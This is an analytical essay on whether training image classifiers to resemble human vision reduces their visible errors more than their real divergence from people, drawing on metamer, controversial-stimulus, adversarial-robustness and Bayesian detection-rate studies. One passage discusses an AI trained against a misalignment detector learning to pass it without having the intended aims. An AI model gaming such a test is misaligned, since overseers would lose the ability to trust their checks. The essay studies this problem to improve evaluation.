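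A metamer keeps everything about the original that the network still represents at that layer. If people can't recognise a dog in the metamer when the original shows one, the network must have discarded something that people need. Recognisable metamers prove much less, because a network that only copied its input from layer to layer would produce metamers identical to the originals.

People still recognise the dog in an adversarial example made from a picture of a dog, but the network does not classify it as one. An unrecognisable metamer is the reverse, because the network classifies it as a dog and people do not. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify pictures close to known dogs as dogs, and not to classify pictures close to known cats as dogs. It does not directly train the network on noise that is far from every photograph, so a network could stop making errors on adversarial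 examples and still have unrecognisable metamers.

### What people see in the metamers

Feather and colleagues made metamers from ten standard image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People easily recognised metamers from early layers, which mostly looked like the originals. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance by the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. People's answers for these had no reliable pattern, so they weren't consistently seeing some other object. Networks trained without labels and networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results.

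The results for Stylized ImageNet support premise 3 most directly. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on this dataset reduces errors on most kinds of distortion. Feather and colleagues made metamers from a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained this way, and people recognised them no better than metamers from the standard versions. The difficulty of comparing errors with divergence doesn't matter if divergence doesn't fall at all.

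People were already near chance at recognising metamers from the last layers, so the divergence there could have shrunk somewhat without making them recognisable. But Feather and colleagues also found no difference in how recognition declined across the layers, including the earlier ones, where people had room to improve.

People recognised the metamers from every adversarially trained image network tested significantly better than those from a standard network of the same design. Training with random alterations of the same size didn't have this effect, so the gain didn't come just from seeing altered pictures. Adding a preference for smooth pictures when making a standard network's metamers also made them easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did.

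The gain was partial, because in every network people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural pictures. The scores may also make the metamers seem clearer than they were, since people choosing from 16 categories can beat chance even on severely distorted pictures.

If networks became more human-like because they became harder to fool, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable metamers. Across 26 standard and adversarially trained networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between the two groups. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though 25 networks are too few to rule out a moderate link.

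A comparison of two modified AlexNets gives more specific evidence. The first filters out fine detail before shrinking its layers' outputs, and the second begins with a stage modelled on the visual cortex. They were equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers much better than the second's, mainly those from its intermediate layers.

Networks that do better on unusual pictures, such as line drawings, silhouettes and distorted photographs, didn't have metamers that were more recognisable either. On two common tests, the correlations between performance and metamer recognisability were −0.16 and −0.17, and neither was significant.

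### Whose peculiarities the metamers reveal

Much of the difference seems to be specific to individual networks, since other networks mostly fail to recognise the same metamers that people can't recognise. Feather and colleagues found that other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often than metamers from standard networks. This suggests that adversarial training removes some but not all of the invariances that a network doesn't share with other networks.

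If each network's metamers fail because of its own peculiarities, a picture that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tested this by adjusting one picture to match the activations of several networks in turn, switching every ten steps. With four convolutional networks, or with three robust ones, late-layer metamers stayed recognisable. With robust vision transformers, the pictures looked natural but scored low on recognisability. The paper used other networks to score recognisability, so people might have scored these pictures differently.

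People may have private invariances too. Nobody can record a person's brain activity in enough detail to make metamers from it, so what looks like a fault in networks could be common to all recognition systems. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely, because changes in training and design greatly reduced the private invariances of networks.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) tried to measure human metamers more directly. They altered photographs step by step, using features from a robust ResNet-50 to guide the changes. People saw the original and the altered picture for 200 milliseconds each, then saw one of them again and said which one was repeated. They were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to changes based on its later ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early layers match human vision less well.

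That result and the finding that metamers become unrecognisable in late layers can both be true, because the experiments tested different things. Kamao and colleagues tested whether people could see any difference, whereas Feather and colleagues tested whether people could name the object. A network can have early layers that record faint textures people miss and late layers that discard information people need to name the object.

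Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for more extreme examples of what a network ignores. A metamer has to match a whole layer, but they tried to preserve only the activation of a single output unit, such as the one for "cup". For a reference picture $x$, their search looked for a picture $x'$ that made

$$\lVert a(x') - a(x) \rVert$$

as large as possible while changing the output unit's activation as little as possible. Here $a$ can stand for the raw pixels or for the activations in an intermediate or deep layer. The search used a picture generator trained on natural images, so its results looked less like noise than most metamers do. The match was loose, and in one test the unit's activation fell by 34% on average.

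They applied the search to a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and 25 people sorted the resulting pictures into 12 categories. People recognised the adversarially trained network's pictures better in every condition, but its advantage narrowed when the search changed deeper layers. Its pictures were most recognisable when the search had changed the raw pixels as much as possible, whereas the standard network's were most recognisable when the search had changed the deep layer.

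People recognised the pictures that most strongly activate the robust network's output units about as well as they recognised natural photographs. The robust network looks almost human by this simpler test alone, but the search by Tausani and colleagues suggests that adversarial training narrowed the difference more at the level of pixels than of poses and whole objects.

The pattern may not hold for all adversarial training. This network was trained against alterations within a limited straight-line distance of the original image. For a network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel value, the pictures' recognisability stayed high or even rose with depth, but it was tested only on other robust networks, not people.

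### Robust networks that disagree

Two networks can seem equally human-like because both agree with people on almost every ordinary photograph. But if they give confident and different answers on a picture that most people agree about, at least one of them must disagree with most people. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared the patterns of similarity that six networks predicted among faces. When the faces were chosen to be controversial instead of random, the pattern in each layer became clearly distinct from those in all the other networks.

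Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with small pictures that was encouraging for adversarial training. When a standard and a robust network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. But when two robust networks disagreed, the pictures were often unrecognisable. Such pictures make it hard to compare categories, because the networks were not trained to label a picture as showing nothing.

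Searching only among pictures that BigGAN can generate reduces this problem, because the results contain object-like forms that people classify fairly consistently. Reznik and colleagues ran 2,688 searches, covering every pairing of their four robust networks and eight classes. They kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination and reran some searches to fill gaps. People then chose between the two networks' labels for each picture.

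| Prediction of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures made to target it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same networks, on pictures made to target the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| Seventeen other robust networks, on all pictures | 67.3% on average |
| Another individual person | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The four scores in the first row had to average 50%, but any one network could still have done much better. To confirm that, Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions and who disagreed with each other about as much as real people do. The network they followed scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the pictures targeting it, so the other three would have averaged about 38%. No network stood out like this in the real experiment, so none of the four draws its category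 boundaries close to where people do.

Ambiguous pictures don't explain the low scores either. Even when all ten people who judged a picture gave it the same label, the networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain of their choice, the majority choice among other people predicted theirs at least 92.6% of the time, while the networks' scores stayed between 48.0% and 52.6%.

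Counting only right and wrong predictions could hide a weak resemblance, so Reznik and colleagues also compared the weight people and networks gave each label. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15. The two transformers didn't score significantly above zero.

Each network did better on pictures that targeted only the other three because the search exploits peculiarities of the two networks it uses, and a network not used in the search mostly doesn't share them. This fits the evidence from metamers. It also means that testing a network on pictures made for other networks can miss much of how it differs from people.

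The 17 other networks are a fairer comparison partly because people might also have weaknesses that only a search targeting their own brains would find, and nobody can run such a search. These networks agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. If they all shared a single non-human way of dividing up the pictures, they should have agreed with one another more often than with people.

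Greater robustness didn't make these networks more like people. Neither their size nor their accuracy, with or without attacks, correlated significantly with how often they agreed with human choices.

Premise 3 requires that a difference remains, and this experiment is good evidence that a large one does. Because all of the networks were robust, it can't show how much adversarial training had already reduced the difference, or that the difference shrank by less than the errors did.

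### Ignoring changes that people find decisive

Training can also replace one difference with another. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that networks are not sensitive enough to changes that matter, as well as being too sensitive to irrelevant ones. The researchers could alter the class-determining content of almost any ImageNet picture without changing the network's hidden activations. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that training networks to resist small alterations could make this insensitivity worse.

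Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why. Let $f(x)$ be the network's label for a picture $x$ and $O(x)$ the label people give it. The two agree on the original picture, and the fault appears when someone finds an altered picture $x^*$ such that

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad \lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

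If some of the pictures within $\epsilon$ of a training picture look like something else to people, adversarial training teaches the network to give them the same answer as the training picture, even though the right answer has changed.

No choice of $\epsilon$ fully solves this, because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by a straight-line distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of that size will not distinguish the pineapple from the goldfinch, while one that ignores only smaller changes may still react to changes people can't see.

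To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits. For each digit, an algorithm found a similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and made the original look more like it. No pixel could change by more than a set limit, either 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered digits. At the 0.4 limit, the algorithm's alterations changed people's answer for 37% of the digits, and the alterations made by hand changed it for 88%.

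The table shows how often networks agreed with people. The columns for altered digits include only those that people now saw as a different digit.

| Network | Unaltered digits | Altered by up to 0.3 | Altered by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training up to 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| ABS, another defence | 99% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant of ABS | 99% | 0% | 8% |

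Agreement is often higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter the network's answer as well. The adversarially trained network was trained only against changes up to 0.3, so the last column is outside its training range.

A mathematical proof showed that another network would keep the correct label for at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it is based on the original label, even when the change makes people read the digit differently.

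Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on "overly robust" features, which predict the label and are hard to change but aren't the ones people use. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit in this collection is an 8, and it is hard to change without altering the image a lot, but it doesn't make the digit an 8. Adversarial training can therefore shift a network from patterns too faint for people to see to crude cues that people wouldn't accept.

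This fault is at least partly fixable. Training with shifted and rotated digits brought networks' answers on the altered digits closer to people's, although networks trained against large alterations still did worse than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that networks trained on both kinds of example together, with labels supplied by people, resisted both faults fairly well.

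The experiment may have little bearing on today's image networks. Networks could resist very large changes to handwritten digits, but the robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested were trained against changes of only 4/255, far too small to turn most objects into something else. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same fault to appear in photographs once networks can resist larger changes.

They also note that adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect inside a network. In robust networks, it is harder to find two pictures that people label differently but that produce nearly the same activations just before the final answer. This fits the improvement in metamers. A network's internal representation can become more human-like overall while its answers become too stable near the training pictures.

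Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested for this fault using small photographs. He altered each picture by at least a set distance while keeping the network confident of the original label. At the largest distance, a standard network still gave that label every time, with nearly 100% confidence. Five people who labelled samples of the pictures were right only 8% of the time and usually answered "cannot tell". An adversarially trained network, which kept 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks, also gave the original label for every altered picture made for it.

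This is weak evidence about adversarial training. The human result at the largest distance comes from only 12 judgments, and people did about as badly on pictures with the same amount of random noise. The five people also saw only pictures made with the standard network. Gaziv and colleagues found that alterations made with robust networks are often meaningful to people, so people might have recognised more of the pictures made with Borji's adversarially trained network.

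### Evidence that the features themselves change

Training networks on human judgments of similarity, as AligNet does, does more than hide the difference, because it reorganises their representations enough to change which photographs they treat as alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks with different starting points became about equally well aligned with people on one set of judgments. But they tested this on ordinary photographs, using the same kind of judgment that the training rewarded, so the result doesn't show whether the networks would also have recognisable metamers or agree with people on controversial pictures.

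Experiments on monkeys provide a more independent test of adversarial training. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust version. Both predicted equally well how neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps monkeys recognise objects, would respond to natural pictures. The researchers then used each network to create pictures meant to raise or lower a neuron's activity by set amounts, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's pictures controlled the neurons much more precisely.

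Training had given the robust network features closer to those of the monkey's brain, but the usual comparison had not shown this. Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) propose controlling neurons as a test because networks' scores on existing comparisons with the brain are becoming too similar to tell the networks apart. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) reports the same advantage for an adversarially trained vision transformer. The pictures from robust networks emphasised shape, while those from other networks emphasised texture.

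The advantage may arise partly because robust networks rely less on fine detail. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* notes that networks that fail to control neurons tend to add fine patterns, to which the neurons respond less. A network that relies less on fine detail has changed the features it uses, and in this respect is more like the monkey's brain, which also makes little use of such detail.

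Using a network to control neurons or what people see requires only that some features overlap. If a network shares half its important features with people, an experimenter can use those to create effective pictures, and the experiment may never reveal the other half. The robust networks in the study by Reznik and colleagues were trained in the same general way as the networks that control neurons well, but they still disagreed with people about many controversial pictures.

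### Comparing the fall in errors with the fall in divergence

Adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise and makes the network's features match monkey neurons better, so it reduces the divergence as well as the errors. Premise 3 is only that the divergence falls by less than the errors do. Whether that is true depends on how researchers compare the two reductions.

One way to check is to calculate, for each measure, how much of the gap between a standard network and people the training closes. Attacks within the usual limit can reduce a standard network's accuracy to zero. Under such attacks, the most robust of the four networks Reznik and colleagues used for their search kept 62.3% accuracy, compared with 79.7% on unaltered photographs. On this measure, training closed a little over three quarters of the gap.

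There is no single matching figure for divergence. For metamers, the share of the gap closed depends on the layer and on how researchers make the metamers. For the controversial pictures, Reznik and colleagues didn't test any standard networks, so we don't know how large the gap was to begin with. Premise 3 is probably true of the late layers in many adversarially trained networks, where much of the difference from people remains, but it may not be true of every layer or every kind of adversarial training.

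To settle the question, researchers would need to train pairs of networks that differ only in the human-like penalty. They would then check that the penalty reduces errors and search both networks for remaining differences, with people judging the results. Few studies do this. Feather and colleagues came closest by comparing networks of the same design trained with adversarial, random or no alterations, but adversarial training uses no human data. The test is most needed for methods that train directly on human judgments, such as AligNet and harmonization, because they could change a network's features in ways that adversarial training doesn't.

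## How much the absence of non-human errors tells an observer

If training a network to be human-like reduces its non-human errors more than it reduces its divergence from humans, finding no such errors is weaker evidence against divergence after training than before. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weaker.

Every network diverges from people a little, so suppose an observer picks an amount that matters and asks only whether a network diverges by more than that. Let $d$ be the share of networks that do. Testing finds a non-human error in a share $s$ of these, called the detection rate, and in a share $f$ of the other networks, where the error may be only a bug. A test is clean if it finds no such error. The probability that a network with a clean test diverges is

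$$P(\text{diverges} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{d(1-s)}{d(1-s) + (1-d)(1-f)}.$$

### An invented example

The first three rows of this table are invented, and the last two follow from them.

| | Before human-like training | After human-like training |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that diverge | 50% | 20% |
| Diverging networks in which testing finds an error | 90% | 20% |
| Other networks in which testing finds an error | 5% | 2% |
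| Share of all networks that diverge unnoticed | 5% | 16% |
| Share of clean networks that diverge | 9.5% | 17% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 networks, 500 diverge before the training. Testing exposes 450 of them and misses 50. Of the 500 that don't diverge, 475 test clean, so 50 of the 525 networks that test clean (about 10%) diverge. After the training, only 200 diverge, but testing exposes 40 of them and misses 160. Of the 800 that don't diverge, 784 test clean, so 160 of the 944 networks that test clean (about 17%) diverge.

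With the training, 300 fewer networks diverge, but 110 more diverge without anyone noticing. People who use every network regardless of the test result are better off, because fewer networks diverge overall. But if people discard every network that makes a non-human error, the networks they keep are almost twice as likely to diverge as they would be without the training.

People also know less about individual networks after the training. Someone who calls a network divergent only when testing finds an error would be wrong about 75 of the 1,000 networks before the training and 176 afterwards. Finding an error is also weaker evidence of divergence, because 95% of the networks with errors diverge before the training, compared with 71% afterwards.

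An observer who knows the new rates will at least not be overconfident. The clean test lowers their estimate only from 20% to 17%, so they can see that it told them little. But suppose the observer knows that just 20% of networks now diverge and still assumes the old detection rates of 90% and 5%. They would calculate

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 2.6\%,$$

which is less than a sixth of the true figure.

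### How far divergence would have to fall

The share of all networks that diverge unnoticed is $d(1-s)$. Writing $d'$ and $s'$ for the rates after training, this share doesn't rise as long as

$$\frac{d'}{d} \le \frac{1-s}{1-s'}.$$

In the example, the share of diverging networks that testing misses rises from 10% to 80%. Unnoticed cases therefore become more common unless divergence falls to an eighth of its old level or lower, from 50% to at most 6.25%. If divergence fell only to 20%, testing would have to catch at least 75% of diverging networks to prevent that increase.

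A clean test could become as reassuring as before with a smaller fall in divergence. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a forum post on a related question, uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds, which separates the two effects of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* applies it to whether an AI has the intended aims, but the same formula works for divergence:

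$$\text{odds after a clean test} = \frac{1-s}{1-f} \times \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

The second factor is the odds of divergence before testing, which training lowers from 1 to 0.25. A clean test multiplies those odds by the first factor, which training raises from 0.105 to 0.816, making a clean result nearly eight times weaker as evidence against divergence. The product, which is the odds of divergence after a clean test, therefore rises from 0.105 to 0.204. To bring it back to 0.105, training would have to reduce the share of all networks that diverge to about 11.4%. If that share were between 6.25% and 11.4%, each clean network would be less likely to diverge than a clean network was before training, but more networks in total would diverge unnoticed because many more would test clean.

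The experiments on adversarial training, harmonization and AligNet didn't measure these detection rates, so the example shows only that the argument's conclusion could be true. If the detection rate after training were 90%, the same fall in divergence would cut unnoticed cases from 5% to 2%.

### Checking a test by planting errors

An observer can learn little from a high pass rate without knowing what share of faults the test catches. *Calibrating alignment evals*, another forum post, gives the example of a 97% pass rate, which means something very different if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%.

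*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to check how well a search detects adversarial examples. The researchers replace only the last layer of a network with one that answers a new yes-or-no question. For each test picture, they make random alterations, some well within the allowed size and some exactly at the limit, and train the new layer until it separates the two groups perfectly. Because the pictures at the limit get a different answer from the original picture, the modified network must have adversarial examples within the allowed range. If a search can't find any, its failure to find them in the original network is very weak evidence that the network has none.

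The researchers applied this check to the original evaluations of 13 published defences against adversarial examples. An evaluation passed if its search found an adversarial example for at least 95% of the pictures, and eleven failed. One search found an adversarial example for only 4% of the pictures, although every picture had one. When the researchers fixed a flaw in that search's code and made it more thorough, the defended network's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

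The other two evaluations were also flawed but passed the check. In one, the search itself worked, but the original researchers had applied it incorrectly. In the other, the planted errors were so easy to find that random guessing usually succeeded. Passing the check is therefore necessary for a good search but doesn't guarantee one.

This check measures how often a search finds errors, whereas $s$ in the example is how often testing exposes divergence. To estimate $s$, researchers could train some networks to rely on a cue that people can't see and others to ignore it, before giving both groups the same human-like training. They would then need to confirm which networks still used the cue and count how many of those the ordinary tests exposed.

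### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

One recent classifier seemed both hard to fool and human-like until researchers searched more thoroughly for its errors. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, based its design partly on the human eye, which makes small involuntary movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution. The classifier receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. Separate readouts from several of its layers each give an answer, and the classifier combines these answers so that no single layer dominates.

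On CIFAR-10, the largest version kept about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. That was close to the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks, though this classifier had no adversarial training.

When Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed much larger changes and altered a photograph of a pear so that the classifier would label it "apple", the pear became two apples, divided by a new edge. A cloud became a snowy mountain. When the same procedure started from plain grey, it produced recognisable objects, whereas with an ordinary network it would have produced something like noise. They took this as a sign that the classifier processed pictures more as people do. They also proposed that a network whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will be hard to fool.

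There were good reasons to take the sign seriously. Alterations made with adversarially trained networks often look meaningful, and Gaziv and colleagues had shown that they can change what people see. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse: whether training networks to produce meaningful alterations also makes them robust. They trained networks so that following the gradient towards a class would add features people associate with it. An image generator guided the training, which used no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 24%, compared with about 38% for adversarial training.

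But gradients that look meaningful were known to be only loosely linked to robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks trained to resist only very small alterations also have such gradients, without being very robust. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They argue that gradients look meaningful when a network reacts less to changes that make a picture unrealistic, such as added static, than to changes that turn it into another realistic picture. Because this condition is relative, a network can meet it while being far too sensitive to both kinds of change.

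In late 2024, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues evaluated the classifier more thoroughly in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with the designers' published code, which produced a somewhat weaker version than the one that had reached 72%.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack, the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
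| Accuracy under the stronger evaluation | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The original test had failed because of gradient masking. Most searches for adversarial examples repeatedly follow the gradient of the loss. When the gradient is masked, it is a poor guide to the nearest alterations that would fool the network, so a search can fail even though such alterations exist. The classifier's randomness and its way of combining layers caused the masking here. The planted-error check would have given a warning, because the original test passed it only 60% of the time.

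On CIFAR-10, the original test lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points and the stronger one by 78. The original test therefore found roughly a third as many errors as the stronger one, which may have missed some too.

It is less clear whether all these errors are non-human. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that a bug in the first version of the evaluation let alterations grow to as much as 20 times the allowed size. Zhang and colleagues corrected the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the classifier under attacks that stayed within the limit. He also showed a lecture audience two pictures altered within that limit and asked them to choose from a short list of labels. Most people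 agreed with the classifier's new answers, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain.

The two apples are human errors by the definition of non-human errors, if they are errors at all. But two pictures that the defence's designer chose can't show how common such cases are. Zhang and colleagues found that some alterations from their own evaluation made sense to people and others didn't. The classifier probably shares some features with people but also relies on others that people don't use, and the two apples revealed only the shared ones.

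Images can also look human-like because of how researchers search for them. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used ordinary CLIP networks, which are easy to fool. They got the usual noise when they adjusted a picture's pixels directly to match a caption. But the same networks produced recognisable volcanoes and city streets when they built the picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers together. The second method favours broad shapes over fine patterns, so its results look natural even though the network would also match noise to the caption. The classifier in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" processes several resolutions at once, which may have steered searches in a similar way.

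This case shows that a low detection rate can go unnoticed, and that pictures that look human don't make up for a weak search. It isn't an example of human-like training removing errors, because nobody trained the classifier on human judgments and the errors were still there.

### Training on a test or holding it out

Training a network on a measure usually lowers the measure's detection rate, because the network can learn to score well on it without changing in the way the measure was supposed to indicate. For instance, once the three-cue classifier has trained on pictures of dogs with cat's fur, an observer can no longer use those pictures to tell a version that uses shape from one that uses the faint pattern.

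*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, the post to which *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* responds, illustrates the difference between training on a test and using it only after training. Suppose that 10% of the AIs a developer trains are aligned, meaning they have the aims the developer intended. A test passes 90% of the aligned AIs and 10% of the others, but any AI that fails could pass after a slight change to its weights. If the developer penalizes AIs for failing the test during training, training will probably make that change, and an AI that passes will still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead uses the test only after training and discards the AIs that fail, 90 aligned AIs and 90 others will pass out of every 1,000, so an AI that passes will have a 50% chance of being aligned.

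The post explains why with an analogy. Someone who wants to give money to a French speaker could ask passers-by to translate a sentence without telling them why. Those who can do it probably speak French. But if a poster announces the sentence and the prize in advance, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

The 10% figure depends on passing the test being much easier than becoming aligned. That may not hold for a network trained on human similarity judgments, because changing its features may be the easiest way to match them. AligNet did reorganise its networks' representations substantially. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* therefore rejects any general rule. Training on a test can reduce faults by more than it weakens the test, and the networks that pass are then better than if the test had been held out.

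Holding a test out also costs more, because developers have to discard the networks that fail it. In the invented example, a developer who discards every network with an error throws away 475 of 1,000 without human-like training and 56 with it. A company that can afford only one large training run may prefer a network with a 20% chance of diverging to one with a 50% chance, even if it can't then tell whether its network diverges.

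A held-out test also becomes less informative with repeated use. If developers change their training method after every failure, they gradually select methods that pass. This pushes networks toward passing, though much less strongly than training directly on the test would.

### New pictures are not enough

Researchers often test a network on pictures held out from its training data, using the same kind of question as in training. The simulations in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* show that this test may reveal little about the network's representation. They used 20 vision networks and the THINGS odd-one-out judgments, with the same kind of linear adjustment as AligNet's teacher.

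The researchers first adjusted each network to predict people's choices. They then used each network in place of the human participants to generate artificial judgments, with as much inconsistency as real people show. They compared all 20 original networks as possible explanations of these judgments, adjusting each one afresh and scoring it on pictures they hadn't used for the adjustment.

With a few thousand judgments, the network that had generated them was correctly identified less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The rate was still below 50% with 100,000 judgments and below 80% with 4.2 million. The mistakes were systematic, and one version of CLIP was often chosen instead of the correct network. Giving every network the same number of adjustable values didn't help. The networks whose representations the adjustment had changed most were generally the hardest to identify,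 because other networks could predict their judgments equally well.

Less flexible adjustments made the right network easier to identify, but the networks then predicted real people's judgments less well. The most flexible adjustment brought several networks close to the noise ceiling on the real judgments, with no clear winner. An observer who looked only at those scores would conclude that several networks were nearly human. The simulations may even overstate how easy it is to identify the right network, because they always included it among the candidates, whereas no candidate has exactly the representation that real people have.

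These results show that a test on new pictures can still miss large differences in representation. They are about choosing between networks, so they don't measure how often a test would detect divergence. The study recommends testing with pictures from outside the range used for fitting, or pictures chosen because networks disagree about them. Metamers and controversial stimuli provide tests of this kind, as long as engineers don't also train on them.

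A good held-out test also has to miss different things from the measure used in training. If both use clear photographs of familiar objects, a network that does well on one will probably do well on the other. Researchers could check this by training networks on one measure and seeing how much worse the other tests become at detecting the remaining differences from humans.

Combining several weak tests can help if they miss different networks. In the invented example, each test misses 80% of the diverging networks after training. If the tests were independent, two would miss 64%, and it would take seven to reach the 75% detection rate that keeps unnoticed cases from rising. Seven tests would also find errors in about 13% of the networks that don't diverge, compared with 2% for one test. If the tests tend to miss the same networks, even seven won't be enough.

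## What people judging a system lose and gain

Premise 4 is that people judging a system rely on non-human errors to learn how it differs from people, and have no equally good substitute. This requires people to notice these errors and draw roughly the right conclusion from them. Most experiments on this use chatbots and similar systems instead of image classifiers, and many treat an error as odd if the system fails at something most people find easy.

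### How people react to odd errors

When a person makes a mistake, it is much stronger evidence of low ability if the task was easy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong maths student gets an easy problem wrong 1% of the time and a weak student 20% of the time. A wrong answer is 20 times as likely from the weak student. If they get a hard problem wrong 60% and 90% of the time, a wrong answer is only 1.5 times as likely from the weak student. Well before chatbots, psychologists tested whether people judge machines in the same way, using automated aids that help people spot targets.

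Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied the question with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults, but it got about a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. The 911 people who predicted its performance expected a steep decline, from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. The researchers model this by supposing that people judge a problem's difficulty for the AI as

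$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A,$$

where $\delta_H$ is its difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its real difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far people project their own difficulties onto the machine.

Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their estimate for another. After a wrong answer, their confidence fell further if the problem was easy for people. The estimates imply that the drop was about 5 percentage points larger for a problem that 9% of people got wrong than for one that 77% got wrong. When a person gave the wrong answer, the difference was about 11 points. So participants treated failures on easy problems as a warning about ChatGPT, though perhaps a weaker one than the same failures by a person.

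People also revise their expectations of a language model more often after seeing it make an error than after seeing it succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 cases in which someone estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model on these cases to predict when people would revise their estimates. Its average predicted probability of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. For instance, a right answer to a basic question about colour did little for people's confidence that a model could handle complex chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change it.

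The same study suggests what happens when a system gives few such warnings. Let $y$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be people's estimate of the chance that it will. The researchers scored people's estimates with

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

averaged over questions and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 1$, right and wrong answers count equally. With $\alpha = 99$, which suits someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of it, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions the model got wrong. Of eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the first setting, 0.569, and the worst at the second, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the scores at the second setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so people were about equally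 overconfident about all eight, and the estimates of $b$ came from the small language model, not directly from people.

When money is at stake, people don't always penalize a system more for errors on easy tasks than for errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and its failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents for each success.

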